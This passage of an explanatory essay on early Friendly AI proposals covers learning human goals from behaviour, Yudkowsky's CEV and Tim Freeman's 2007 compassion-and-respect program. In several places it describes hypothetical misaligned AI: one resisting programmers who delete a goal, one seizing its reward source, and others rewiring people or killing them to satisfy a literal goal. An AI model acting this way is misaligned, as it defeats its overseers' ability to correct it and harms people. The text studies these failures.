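# Inferring What Others Want from Their Behaviour as a Route to Friendly AI

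## The Friendly AI problem and the proposal to learn goals by watching

Friendly AI was an early community of researchers and enthusiasts' name for an artificial intelligence whose goals are, and remain, good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, brought the term into use around 2001. It spread through SL4, a mailing list he founded, another mailing list on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and later the web forum LessWrong. Researchers now call much the same problem AI alignment.

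Participants who worried about the problem did not expect anyone to control a far more capable AI by force, so they thought its goals had to be good. They disagreed about where those goals would come from. One proposal was that the AI could watch people, work out what they want, and act accordingly, so nobody would need to write its goals down. Much of the idea's appeal is that people do this with one another all the time.

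### What "Friendly" meant

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term "Friendly AI" for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The term left open how to produce this behaviour, and did not mean copying the human instincts for friendship. But because Yudkowsky expected AIs to improve themselves far past the human level, perhaps quickly, he ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false.

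Yudkowsky concluded that a Friendly AI could not depend on explicit instructions for every situation, because the right action depends on facts that its programmers may not have. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would pick whichever side actually reduces accidents. Yudkowsky also wanted an AI that could recover from its programmers' errors, including errors about what Friendliness is, which an AI that simply stored their opinions could not do.

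By 2012 the emphasis had moved from an AI's actions to its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) described the task in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* as getting an AI's goal system "to want what we want" before the AI improves itself beyond human control.

### Why not write the goals down?

Muehlhauser and Helm also gave one of the fuller arguments against the obvious approach of programming the goals in directly. They imagined an all-powerful genie that permanently enforces, everywhere, whatever consistent moral principles its owner supplies. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running one blissful experience on a loop. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If asked to satisfy human desires, it might find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground than to build a world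 that suits them as they are. Rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics have a different problem, which is that they conflict or fail to cover a case their author did not foresee.

The genie causes harm because it is both powerful enough to reach outcomes that nobody pictured and literal in following instructions. Muehlhauser and Helm offered these counterexamples as aids to intuition, with evidence from psychology and neuroscience to follow. The counterexamples cannot prove that every possible formula fails, but they are easy to produce for every well-known moral theory, which is a reason not to rely on the next one.

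The same problem arises with much more modest goals. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an "Outcome Pump", a time machine that keeps resetting events until a specified result occurs. Its user wants to rescue his mother from a burning building. He can't give the machine instructions in English, so he identifies her by photograph and specifies her distance from the building's centre. An explosion that throws her body across the street would meet that specification. Yudkowsky (2004) similarly argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed something close to this training.

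Muehlhauser and Helm quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1984 against assuming that people know what they want and merely struggle to express it. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", he wrote. If Minsky was right, goals are hard to write down partly because they are ambiguous, and a system that tried to learn them by watching people would face the same difficulty.

### The vocabulary, with one commuter

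Suppose Nadia either cycles to work or takes the bus, and a neighbour who sees her leave each morning wonders what she cares about. Nadia is an *agent* because it is useful to explain her behaviour by saying that she wants something and acts to get it. Her *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes she prefers, such as 10 for arriving dry and on time, 6 for arriving wet and on time, and 3 for arriving dry but late. A *reward function* instead gives a number to each situation or action along the way, perhaps minus 1 for every minute of travel and minus 20 for a soaking. An observer who uses a reward function assumes that Nadia tries to get the highest total over time.

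The difference between reward and utility matters especially for machines. Muehlhauser and Helm pointed out that an AI whose only goal is to maximise its reward may take control of the source of that reward, whereas a utility function can assign value directly to states of the world.

Nadia's *policy* is the full description of what she does in each situation. She cycles when the sky is clear and takes the bus in the rain. Her *planner* is whatever turns her reward function into that policy, including her biases and lapses, such as a habit of leaving home without checking the forecast.

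The neighbour sees only what Nadia does. To get from there to what she wants, he can use *Bayesian updating*. He begins with a *prior*, the probability he gives to each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. He then multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what he saw, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

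Suppose he thinks Nadia is equally likely to mainly want to stay dry or to mainly want to save money. If she mainly wants to stay dry, she would take the bus on 90% of wet mornings, and if she mainly wants to save money, she would take it on 30%. When she takes the bus on a wet morning, the probability that she mainly wants to stay dry rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), which is 75%. A second wet morning on the bus raises it to 90%.

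The neighbour's inference depends heavily on the figures of 90% and 30%, which describe Nadia's planner as well as her wants. If she had cycled off into the rain, the neighbour could have concluded either that she does not mind getting wet or that she had forgotten the forecast again.

### An AI that is unsure of its own goals

In his 2001 design, Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to the AI's own goals. He began with a problem that arises when an AI is certain of its goals. Suppose the programmers of an AI with three such goals decide to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue only two of its present goals if it allows the change and all three if it prevents it, so it resists.

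His remedy was to have the AI treat its description of Friendliness as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself, which could be wrong just as a description of the sky can be. He called this "external reference semantics". The AI then treats what the programmers type as evidence about Friendliness. In his worked example, the AI is 90% sure that some action X is Friendly, and it has estimates of how often programmers comment and how often they make mistakes. Over 100,000 imagined cases, this gives the following figures.

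| What the programmer does | Cases where X is Friendly | Cases where X is unFriendly | Probability that X is Friendly, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that X is Friendly | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Says that X is unFriendly | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Says nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One remark practically settles the matter, even against a strong prior. The last row is more interesting for the proposal to learn by watching, because it shows what an AI can learn from silence, which it can observe without anyone meaning to tell it anything. Programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones, so their silence is weak evidence of consent.

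An AI built this way also has a reason to consult its programmers. If it would pick the right description of Friendliness 90% of the time after consulting them and 50% of the time otherwise, consulting them serves its goal, whatever that goal turns out to be.

Yudkowsky himself identified two weak points. First, attaching adjustable numbers to goals does not achieve the intended effect. If a typed message simply raises the weight on a goal, the AI's real target may become the message, and it will have a motive to produce messages. Second, the AI gives weight to what programmers say because it believes that they know about Friendliness, and it believes this, at least at the start, because the programmers typed it in. Some assumption about whose evidence counts has to come from outside the evidence. Yudkowsky called this circularity real and irreducible, though not fatal.

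### Starting from a model of the mind

Programmers are few, and they can be wrong about their own wishes. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004 to address both problems. In his central example, a man called Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it is there. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his volition, because Fred would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was.

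The AI predicts what a person would want by combining its knowledge of the world with a complete readout of the person's brain state or an approximate model of their mind. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to everyone. The AI acts on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, but only where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky considered ordinary programming "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for this and assumed that someone would teach a generally intelligent AI to do it.

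The extrapolation can overturn a settled decision as well as a mistaken guess. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because, he says, Steve is a danger to others. Someone who could read Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

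He knew that an extrapolated wish could end up far from what the person wants now. He proposed measuring how unpredictable the wish is ("spread"), how far it contradicts itself ("muddle") and how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now ("distance"). As these increase, the case for acting should weaken faster than the case for refraining. If the uncertainty is too great, a young Friendly AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

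CEV requires considerably more than watching. Fred's behaviour is an obvious source for a model of his mind, but he would ask for box A whether he liked box A or wanted a diamond and wrongly guessed that it was inside. To tell these apart, the AI needs to know what Fred believed. In the case of Steve, it also needs to know which of his own motives Fred would disown.

### The argument from human empathy

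A more optimistic argument appeared on LessWrong in *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a thread that opened in or shortly before February 2011. The thread discussed *The Singularity*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on the prospect that intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones. One commenter suggested that an AI could learn human values from training, as it learns to read handwriting, and ask the user about ambiguous cases. Another, whom a fellow participant calls Jacob, thought this was the straightforward approach. He was most likely Jacob Cannell, who was blogging about AGI safety and neuroscience between 2010 and 2015, according to *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*.

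Jacob argued that people already model other agents and their goals, and that through love and empathy they come to value others' well-being as part of their own goals. He saw no reason why this system should be harder to build than the rest of a human-like AGI. Engineers could keep the circuitry for love and empathy, remove the less attractive parts of human motivation, and teach the AI right and wrong in ordinary language, as parents teach a child. Each generation of AIs could then build a somewhat better one, a process he called a "benevolence explosion".

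His critics replied that the process has to start from the right values and preserve them accurately, since an AI has no reason to build a successor with different values. Jacob answered that people have children without first solving morality. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a child with bad values is about as powerful as other people, while the AIs under discussion would be more powerful.

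The human case shows that one mind can both model others and care about them, but later writers disagree about whether modelling others leads to caring about them. Conjecture's *empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that empathy did not need to evolve specially. On this account, a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards represents another person's situation in much the same way as its own, and so responds to both with similar feelings. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that an adult who likes tofu does not come to like feta by accident, even though the two are similar, because he can tell them apart. It argues that a competent mind can likewise tell its own pain from someone else's.

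The reply seems the stronger of the two for a very capable AI, which should confuse itself with others less often than people do. But it does not refute Jacob, who was talking about circuitry that engineers would deliberately build in. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers this deliberate approach and asks how something like human social instincts might serve as a starting point for an AGI's motivation. There, however, his claim that caring would be no harder than the rest becomes a claim about a particular mechanism, which someone must first identify.

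### Finding out what people want, and acting on it

Much of the argument conflated the claim that an AI can learn what people want with the claim that it will help them get it. A con artist, for example, learns what people want in order to exploit them.

Yudkowsky had drawn the distinction in 2001 with a series of imagined conversations. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests that this is not what he meant by love, the AI does not dispute this. "So what?" it replies. "Off we go!" More information about the programmer would not help, because nothing in the AI's goals refers to what he meant. When the designers patch the AI to pursue his satisfaction with its goals, it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. A better design treats his words as evidence of what a sane version of him wants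 and accepts the correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest. After further work, the AI checks with him before acting.

In the Chalmers thread, one participant suggested that an AI told to make paperclips might reflect on why its makers had wanted paperclips and adopt their deeper purpose. Another answered that people use contraception even though they know evolution shaped their desires so that they would spread their genes. On this view, learning where a goal came from does not replace the goal. An AI with the goal of maximising the number of dogs would fill the solar system with tiny Chihuahuas, and would never consult its designer's ideals unless someone had built it to do so. Jacob objected that values do change with knowledge, as when a priest loses his faith. His opponent answered that the priest had served God as a means to happiness, helping others and understanding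 the universe, and still had those goals after losing his faith.

Philosophers also disagree about whether intelligence brings good values. Greater rationality brings better values if Kant was right, but if Hume was right that values are independent of intelligence, a cleverer AI will only be better at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Most people who worked on Friendly AI sided with Hume. The proposal to learn by watching is compatible with his view because it relies on the designer to make the AI's goal refer to what people want. Everything the AI learns then counts as evidence about what they want, so better learning improves its conduct. Without such a goal, better learning about people only makes the AI more effective at something else. In 2004 Yudkowsky said the hard part was designing a goal framework that would not wipe out humanity by default, and he ranked choosing "something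 nice to do with the AI" below that problem.

The proposal involves several steps, and Tim Freeman tried to implement them all in a program he published in 2007. First, the designer decides whom the AI will watch and what will count as evidence, such as choices, speech or brain scans. The AI then computes the goals that would explain this evidence. It has to allow for people's mistakes, or it will conclude that Fred likes empty boxes. It must then extend the result to situations in which it has never seen anyone choose, including those that its own powers bring about, and act while still uncertain about what people want. Finally, somebody has to check the inference. One commenter in the Chalmers thread, who had worked in software testing, asked how he could ever become convinced that an AI knew his wants better than he did.

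## An early design from start to finish: Tim Freeman's 2007 program

Tim Freeman, who took part in the SL4 mailing list, published a paper and source code for an AI that learns what people want by watching them. He called the paper "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence", and he answered objections to it on the list in late 2007. One message, *UCaRtMaAI paper* (2007), takes its heading from the paper's initials. ("Isn't that a horrible title?" he asked.)

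In Freeman's program, the designer chooses which people count and sets a few numerical values. The AI then studies how people behave, estimates how much each person would value any situation it could bring about, and combines the estimates into a single score. It acts to maximize that score.

### Explaining everyone's behaviour at once

The AI starts from a record of past behaviour and looks for programs that would reproduce it. A complete explanation has several parts. One part represents a person's beliefs. It takes the AI's estimate of the person's state of mind and returns what the person expects, including what they expect the AI to do. Other parts represent what the person perceives, how their mind works and what they want. The part for wants gives each situation a whole number, the person's utility.

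Because beliefs and wants are separate parts, the AI can explain Fred's request for box A by supposing either that he is mistaken about where the diamond is or that he likes empty boxes. It needs the rest of his behaviour to choose between them. If Fred has spent years saving for a diamond, the empty-box explanation needs a special exception for boxes, which makes it longer.

Freeman's AI explains everyone's behaviour together, so other people's behaviour is also evidence about Fred. The explanation needs only one general account of how people form beliefs, but each quirk of Fred's makes the explanation longer. The AI therefore tends to assume that Fred is like other people until his behaviour suggests otherwise.

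The AI keeps many explanations and gives each one a probability. Suppose one explanation has a probability of 70% and puts Fred's utility for getting the diamond at 800, and the only alternative puts it at 300. The AI then estimates his utility as 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 300, or 650.

### The speed prior

Infinitely many programs can reproduce any finite record of behaviour, so the AI needs a rule for weighting them before it looks at the evidence. Freeman used a speed prior, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which favours programs that are both short and fast. Roughly, a program that is ℓ bits long and runs for t steps gets a weight proportional to

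2^(−ℓ) / t

Under the speed prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's weight, and so does each doubling of its running time. Suppose one explanation is 100 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, while another is 98 bits long and takes 1,048,576 steps. Based on length alone, the second is four times as probable. But it takes 1,024 times as many steps, so under the speed prior the first is 256 times as probable.

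The better-known Solomonoff prior, which depends only on program length, cannot be computed exactly. Adding a penalty for slow programs makes exact computation possible, at least in principle.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gave the first results on how well such priors predict. It showed that Schmidhuber's version can predict a sequence with no randomness if some reasonably fast program generates the sequence. Whether that version also works for sequences that involve chance remained open. This matters here because human behaviour looks partly random to any observer who can't see all its causes. The paper also proposed a variant that handles chance, provided that a fast program can estimate the probabilities.

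Freeman's design would therefore have some theoretical support as a way to predict what people do. Inferring their goals is harder. A later proof shows that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

### Compassion and respect

The AI must also give weight to the utilities it has estimated. In *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, Freeman (2007) described two weights for each person. The AI multiplies any gain to a person from an action by their *compassion coefficient*, and any loss by their *respect coefficient*. It then adds up the results for everyone.

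Suppose an act would raise one person's utility by 30 units and lower another's by 20. If compassion and respect are both 1, the total is 30 − 20 = +10, and the AI takes from the second person to give to the first. If respect is 10 instead, the total is 30 − 200 = −170, and the AI leaves them both alone.

Another list member, Joshua Fox, asked why the AI needed two coefficients when it could give different people different weights instead. Freeman replied that an AI with equal coefficients would behave like Robin Hood, taking money, or even internal organs, from anyone whose loss was slightly smaller than someone else's gain. Well-informed people who enjoyed having more status than their neighbours "would want to get rid of the AI". Freeman wanted to avoid that conflict, so he looked for a ratio at which the vast majority of people would be no worse off if someone built the AI and it worked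 as designed.

A very high ratio has the opposite problem, because almost everything anyone does harms somebody a little. Freeman pointed out that his own breathing used oxygen that others could have had. An AI that also needed oxygen, and had respect but no compassion, would probably kill itself to avoid this harm.

Freeman would have set the ratio as high as he could while still having the AI prevent most violent crime. Stopping an attack helps the victim and thwarts the attacker, so the AI intervenes only if the victim's loss would be more than the ratio times the attacker's gain. Freeman guessed that a ratio of about 10 would work. He suggested finding the right number by showing the AI videos of violent crimes and comparing its estimates of the victims' losses and the attackers' gains.

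The table shows the AI's total for three acts when compassion is 1. The utilities are invented for illustration.

| Act | Respect = 1 | Respect = 10 | Respect = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take from one person (−20) to give to another (+30) | +10 | −170 | −1,970 |
| Stop an assault (victim +300, attacker −20) | +280 | +100 | −1,700 |
| Stop a petty theft (victim +50, thief −20) | +30 | −150 | −1,950 |

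At a ratio of 10, the AI stops the assault and does not redistribute anyone's property, as Freeman intended. It also lets the thief go, because it counts the thief's disappointment ten times over.

Which of the two coefficients applies also depends on the baseline used to measure gains and losses. Suppose the AI has supplied free medicine for years and then stops. The patients are worse off than they were last year, but no worse off than if the AI had never existed. The tenfold weight applies only if the baseline is last year.

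### "Please get an apple for me"

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also posted to SL4, asked how the AI would know whether to buy or pick an apple, and which shop to go to, if a man said "please get an apple for me". The man's words are an action like any other, so the AI has to infer what he hoped to achieve by saying them. That depends on what he thought the AI would do on hearing them, which depends in turn on what he thinks the AI believes about him. Wei Dai asked how Freeman would break this cycle.

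Freeman thought it was a good example and promised to discuss it more explicitly in the paper. He said the answer would depend on how the man and other people had behaved in the past. The cycle stops because each explanation already contains a program for the man's beliefs, and its outputs include what he expects the AI to do. Any further "he thinks that I think" has to happen inside that program or the one for the workings of his mind. The speed prior favours short, fast programs, so the reasoning inside them cannot go on for ever.

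The reply shows that the calculation has an answer, but the answer may be wrong. People often leave things out because they expect the listener to fill them in. Suppose the man is allergic to one variety of apple and assumes the AI has noticed. The explanation that he considers what the AI knows about him is longer than the explanation that he repeats a familiar phrase. The AI will favour the shorter explanation until it has seen enough of his requests, and his reactions to what he was given, to justify the longer one. His expectations will also change as he gets to know the AI, so his requests from the first week may be a poor guide to what he means a year later.

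### Adding one person's wants to another's

Wei Dai's other objection concerned the step where the AI combines different people's utilities. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change how that person behaves, so the AI cannot tell from behaviour which version is correct. A LessWrong post, *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, gives an example with three possible states of the world, X, Y and Z. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 describe the same preferences as −1, 1 and 5, because doubling the first set and subtracting 1 gives the second.

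Choices that involve no risk reveal even less. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) cites a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu on when a utility function can represent a person's ranking of outcomes. Any other function that keeps the outcomes in the same order represents the ranking equally well, so utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for X, Y and Z would be no better than 0, 2 and 3. To tell these apart, an observer has to see choices that involve risk. A person whose utilities are 0, 1 and 3, for instance, is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of Z and otherwise X. Even perfect information about such gambles does not help with Wei Dai's problem.

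Freeman replied that his program stores utility as a whole number with a limited number of bits, so everyone's utility runs from, say, 0 to 1,023. Multiplying a utility function by a constant would in many cases push it past the maximum. Explanations of a person's behaviour that exceed the maximum fail, and the calculation excludes them. Because everyone's utility is on the same scale, the AI can take a weighted average.

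A maximum rules out some versions of the same preferences, but 174,251 still fit between 0 and 1,023, including utilities of 0, 1 and 3, of 0, 2 and 6, and of 500, 600 and 800. The choice among them affects what the AI does. Suppose the first person's utilities for X, Y and Z are 0, 1 and 3, and a second person's are 0, 2 and 1. The totals are 0, 3 and 4, so the AI chooses Z. If the program had instead represented the second person's preferences as 0, 6 and 3, which fit the same behaviour, the totals would be 0, 7 and 6, and the AI would choose Y.

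The speed prior favours some of these versions over others because a short program can produce some numbers more easily. That gives the AI a way to choose a scale, but how much one person counts against another shouldn't depend on which numbers are easy to compute.

The program could instead rescale each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1,023. This would remove the ambiguity, but other ways of putting people on a common scale give different results. Suppose Amir and Beth disagree about four options, W, X, Y and Z. One method scores each person's worst option 0 and their best 10. The other gives each person 100 points to divide among the options in proportion to how much they like each one.

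| | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir, same range | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | |
| Beth, same range | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | |
| Total | 0 | 10 | 11 | 9 | Y |
| Amir, 100 points | 0 | 91 | 9 | 0 | |
| Beth, 100 points | 0 | 0 | 53 | 47 | |
| Total | 0 | 91 | 62 | 47 | X |

The points system favours Amir because he strongly likes only one option and can put nearly all his points on it. Each method treats the two people alike in some sense, but nothing in their behaviour shows which sense is right.

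Later work also has to choose how to normalise preferences. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which compares an AI agent's preferences with those of the person it acts for, notes that many normalisations are possible, each with a shift and a scaling factor. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a person's preferences with a vector of weights, one for each feature of an outcome. Rescaling the weights does not change the preferences, so the paper sets either the sum of the weights or the length of the vector to 1.

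These two conventions are interchangeable for one person, but the choice between them matters when several people's preferences are added together. A person who cares about a single feature has a weight of 1 under both. A person who cares equally about two features has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 under the first convention and about 0.71 and 0.71 under the second, so switching from the first to the second increases that person's influence by 41%.

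One advantage of Freeman's bounded scale, as he later pointed out, is that it stops people from getting their way by caring enormously about everything, because anyone who puts most of the scale into one want has less left for the others. In his example, Alice is obsessed with cookies and, on a scale of 0 to 1,000, rates life without a cookie at 100 and death at 50. Bob finds her irritating and would gain 100 if she died. Alice gets the cookie if there is one to give away, but if there isn't, an AI that simply adds utilities kills her, because Bob's gain is larger than her loss of 50.

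The AI would multiply Alice's loss by the respect coefficient of ten to get 500, which is enough to save her from Bob but not from six people like him, whose gains total 600. The scale is flawed because it measures her wish to stay alive only relative to her wish for cookies.

### Can a theorem or human judgement settle the scale?

Freeman's weighted average has some support from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses. If the AI obeys the standard axioms of expected utility and never goes against a preference that everybody shares, its utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utility functions. But the theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling a person's utilities has the same effect as doubling that person's weight, so the theorem does not answer Wei Dai's question.

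The respect coefficient also breaks the theorem's conditions. Suppose the AI could toss a coin to decide which of two people gains 30 and which loses 20. Each gains 5 on average, so both want the toss. If the AI applies its coefficients to each result separately, it scores both heads and tails at −170 and refuses something that everyone wants. If it applies them to the average gains, it scores the toss at +10 and accepts, even though it would reject either result on its own, which violates the axioms. Freeman might well have accepted this drawback, since he introduced respect to stop the AI from simply adding up gains and losses.

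Freeman also defended comparing utilities on the grounds that people do it all the time. Most would agree that one person's desire to stay alive tomorrow is greater than another's desire to eat dinner. If human brains can make such comparisons, he argued, the Church–Turing thesis implies that some algorithm can too.

This is a good reason to think an AI could learn to imitate human comparisons, but it does not show that a scale from 0 to 1,023 reproduces them. People also agree less about close cases than about life and dinner. Harsanyi proposed that an observer could compare lives by imagining being in each person's position. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps part of this idea but revises it substantially, and notes that Harsanyi supposed all observers would rank the lives the same way. If observers rank them differently, the AI has to choose whose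 comparisons to use.

Another option is to avoid adding. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), most attempts to combine values in AI use some form of utilitarian sum or a majority vote, but a few use alternatives such as the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains. Doubling one person's utilities doubles every option's product, so the options' ranking stays the same. For the two people whose utilities for X, Y and Z are 0, 1 and 3 and 0, 2 and 1, the products are 0, 2 and 3. Tripling the second person's utilities changes the products to 0, 6 and 9, and Z still wins.

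The Nash product therefore deals with half of Wei Dai's objection, but it still depends on where each scale starts. Adding 3 to all the first person's utilities makes the products 0, 8 and 6, so Y wins. A designer who uses the Nash product has to decide what counts as zero for each person, which is much the same decision as choosing the baseline for compassion and respect.

Adding utilities also raises the question of whose utilities to count, and from what time. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* considers a highly intelligent AI that maximises the sum of utilities of everyone who ever exists. Such an AI might kill everyone alive and create people who are easier to please, or persuade people to be content with the world as it is. Freeman's respect coefficient heavily penalises the killing, but whether the AI would use persuasion depends on whether it judges the future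 by what people want now or by what they will want after it has persuaded them.

Freeman had asked for better ideas and pointed out that a Friendly AI would regularly have to choose between helping one person and helping another. He was right that it needs some common scale or baseline. His whole-number range provides one, but choosing that range means deciding how much people should count, which the AI could not have learned by watching them. The decision also affects the figure of 10, because comparing a victim's loss with an attacker's gain means comparing two people's utilities. If the attacker's scale doubled, the AI in the table would score the assault at 300 − 400 = −100 and not intervene.

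### Peter McCluskey's criticisms

In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey (2007) thought Freeman's paper clarified many of the problems people would have to solve to live alongside a superhuman AI. His main complaint was that Freeman adjusted the settings until particular cases matched intuition, which gives little assurance about cases nobody has imagined.

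Freeman worried about whether an AI that fetches groceries would pay the grocer. McCluskey thought this concern was misplaced. He argued that if property rights are good for people, the AI should discover this by working out what people want and how property rights affect them. If it settles on something else, it may have found something better, provided that other ways of checking the AI show no flaws. He suspected that the worry about the grocer arose because there were no good ways to check the AI.

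The same complaint applies to the respect coefficient. The AI's estimate of a victim's loss should already reflect how much the victim minds, so it is not obvious why the loss should count ten times. Freeman's answer was that most people should have no reason to oppose the AI. That is a sensible aim, but Freeman chose it himself rather than inferring it from behaviour.

McCluskey also discussed Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward should outweigh everything else. Freeman had written that if Heaven and Hell entered into a decision about buying apples, "the outcome seems difficult to predict". McCluskey did not think this showed a problem. He argued that people are bad at reasoning about very small probabilities, so if a rational AI disagrees with human intuition about the wager, the humans are more likely to be wrong.

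Freeman's bounded scale limits the wager somewhat, since no reward can be worth more than 1,023. It also creates a problem that neither of them raised in this exchange. Suppose a believer would give up any earthly pleasure for a 1-in-10,000 improvement in her chance of Heaven. If Heaven is worth 1,023 and Hell 0, an apple can be worth at most about 0.1 to her. The scale uses only whole numbers, so this rounds to zero and the AI has no reason to fetch her an apple.

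McCluskey's third criticism was that he could find no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utility functions from behaviour, though he had not read the source code and thought it might help. The missing explanation weakens his other two points, because he was willing to trust the AI over human intuition about property and Pascal's wager only on the assumption that it would infer people's wants correctly.

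### Why nobody could run it

McCluskey said the design came close to what people would need "if we had unlimited computing power". Freeman told Wei Dai that he could not work out what the AI would do about the apple, because he lacked the brainpower to run its algorithm.

One reason is the number of possible explanations. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, different programs of 1,000 bits, and 1,000 bits can store only about 125 characters of text. A program that describes how even one person perceives, believes and wants things would have to be far longer.

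The speed prior does not make the search manageable. Filan and colleagues proved that neither Schmidhuber's version nor their own is computable in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. They showed that theirs is computable in doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n), where n is the amount of data. For n = 10, that is about 10^308. Exponential time is enough if a fast program generated the data, but the computing time for an AI that learns by watching people would still multiply by a constant factor with each additional observation.

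The AI also has to choose what to do. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^100 100-step plans, and it has to estimate how each would affect everyone. Freeman kept this search finite by having the AI ignore anything beyond a fixed time. Fox suggested giving steadily less weight to later utility instead. Freeman replied that he would then not know how to limit the search, and that the AI might also put off helping anyone. If it discounts utility by 10% a year while the economy grows by 20%, money that would buy 100 units of utility today would buy 120 next year, which the AI values at 108 today. It would have the same reason to wait each year until circumstances changed. Freeman thought the AI might estimate how people discount the future along with their utilities, but he had not worked out how. Practical algorithms avoid searching all possible programs by considering only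 a limited family of reward functions that the designer chooses in advance.

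## Choosing whom to watch and what counts as evidence

Tim Freeman's program began with a list of the people whose wants it should estimate. Without such a list, an AI needs some way to tell which things want anything. Its designer also has to decide which kinds of behaviour to treat as evidence and what to assume people knew when they acted. Each decision can change what the AI concludes from the same events.

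### A utility function for a falling stone

An observer can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. If a utility function gives 1 to whatever a thermostat does next and 0 to everything else it could have done, the thermostat maximises that function at every moment. The same construction works for a robot vacuum cleaner or a falling stone. Defenders of the utility framework generalised this on LessWrong, arguing that if a computer can reproduce a thing's behaviour, then maximising some computable utility function gives the same behaviour.

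The claim is true but would be no use to an AI trying to help the stone, because the stone scores 1 whatever happens to it, so nothing can make it better or worse off. Critics on the forum added that the function cannot predict behaviour, since someone has to find out what the thermostat will do before they can assign the 1.

Defenders replied that people find it useful to know one another's motives. This is true mainly because people can do so many different things. If we know that Nadia has to be at work by nine, we can rule out most of what she might otherwise do this morning. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so knowing its "goal" rules out very little.

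### When an agent is the better explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what something will do. Under the *physical stance*, the observer applies the laws of physics to whatever the thing is made of. Under the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this distinction into a calculation. It describes a "device" by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. Either description can fit any behaviour, so the calculation compares how well each one explains it.

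Three of Dennett's examples show how the answer varies. Someone who thinks that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule of heating the room whenever it is too cold is about as simple as the goal of keeping the room near a set temperature. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

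If the observer starts out thinking that the two descriptions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a toy vehicle passes six junctions, each with four exits and its own floor colour. If the vehicle is a device, it has a fixed exit for each colour. The observer does not know which exit goes with which colour, so the probability of the route it took is (1/4)^6, or 1 in 4,096. If it is an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of four parking bays. The route it took is the only shortest route to the red bay, so its probability is 1 in 4. If the observer initially thought a device and an agent equally likely, the probability that the vehicle is an agent is now 99.9%.

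Now suppose all six floors are grey and the vehicle drives straight on every time, again by the shortest route to a bay. A device needs only one rule to do this, and the observer had a 1 in 4 chance of guessing it. The probabilities are equal, as they roughly are for the thermostat.

Orseau and colleagues ran a more complex version in which a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The devices react to the square ahead and to their own last move, while the agents head for a balloon but sometimes take a wrong step. The odds below follow from the probabilities in their paper.

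| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
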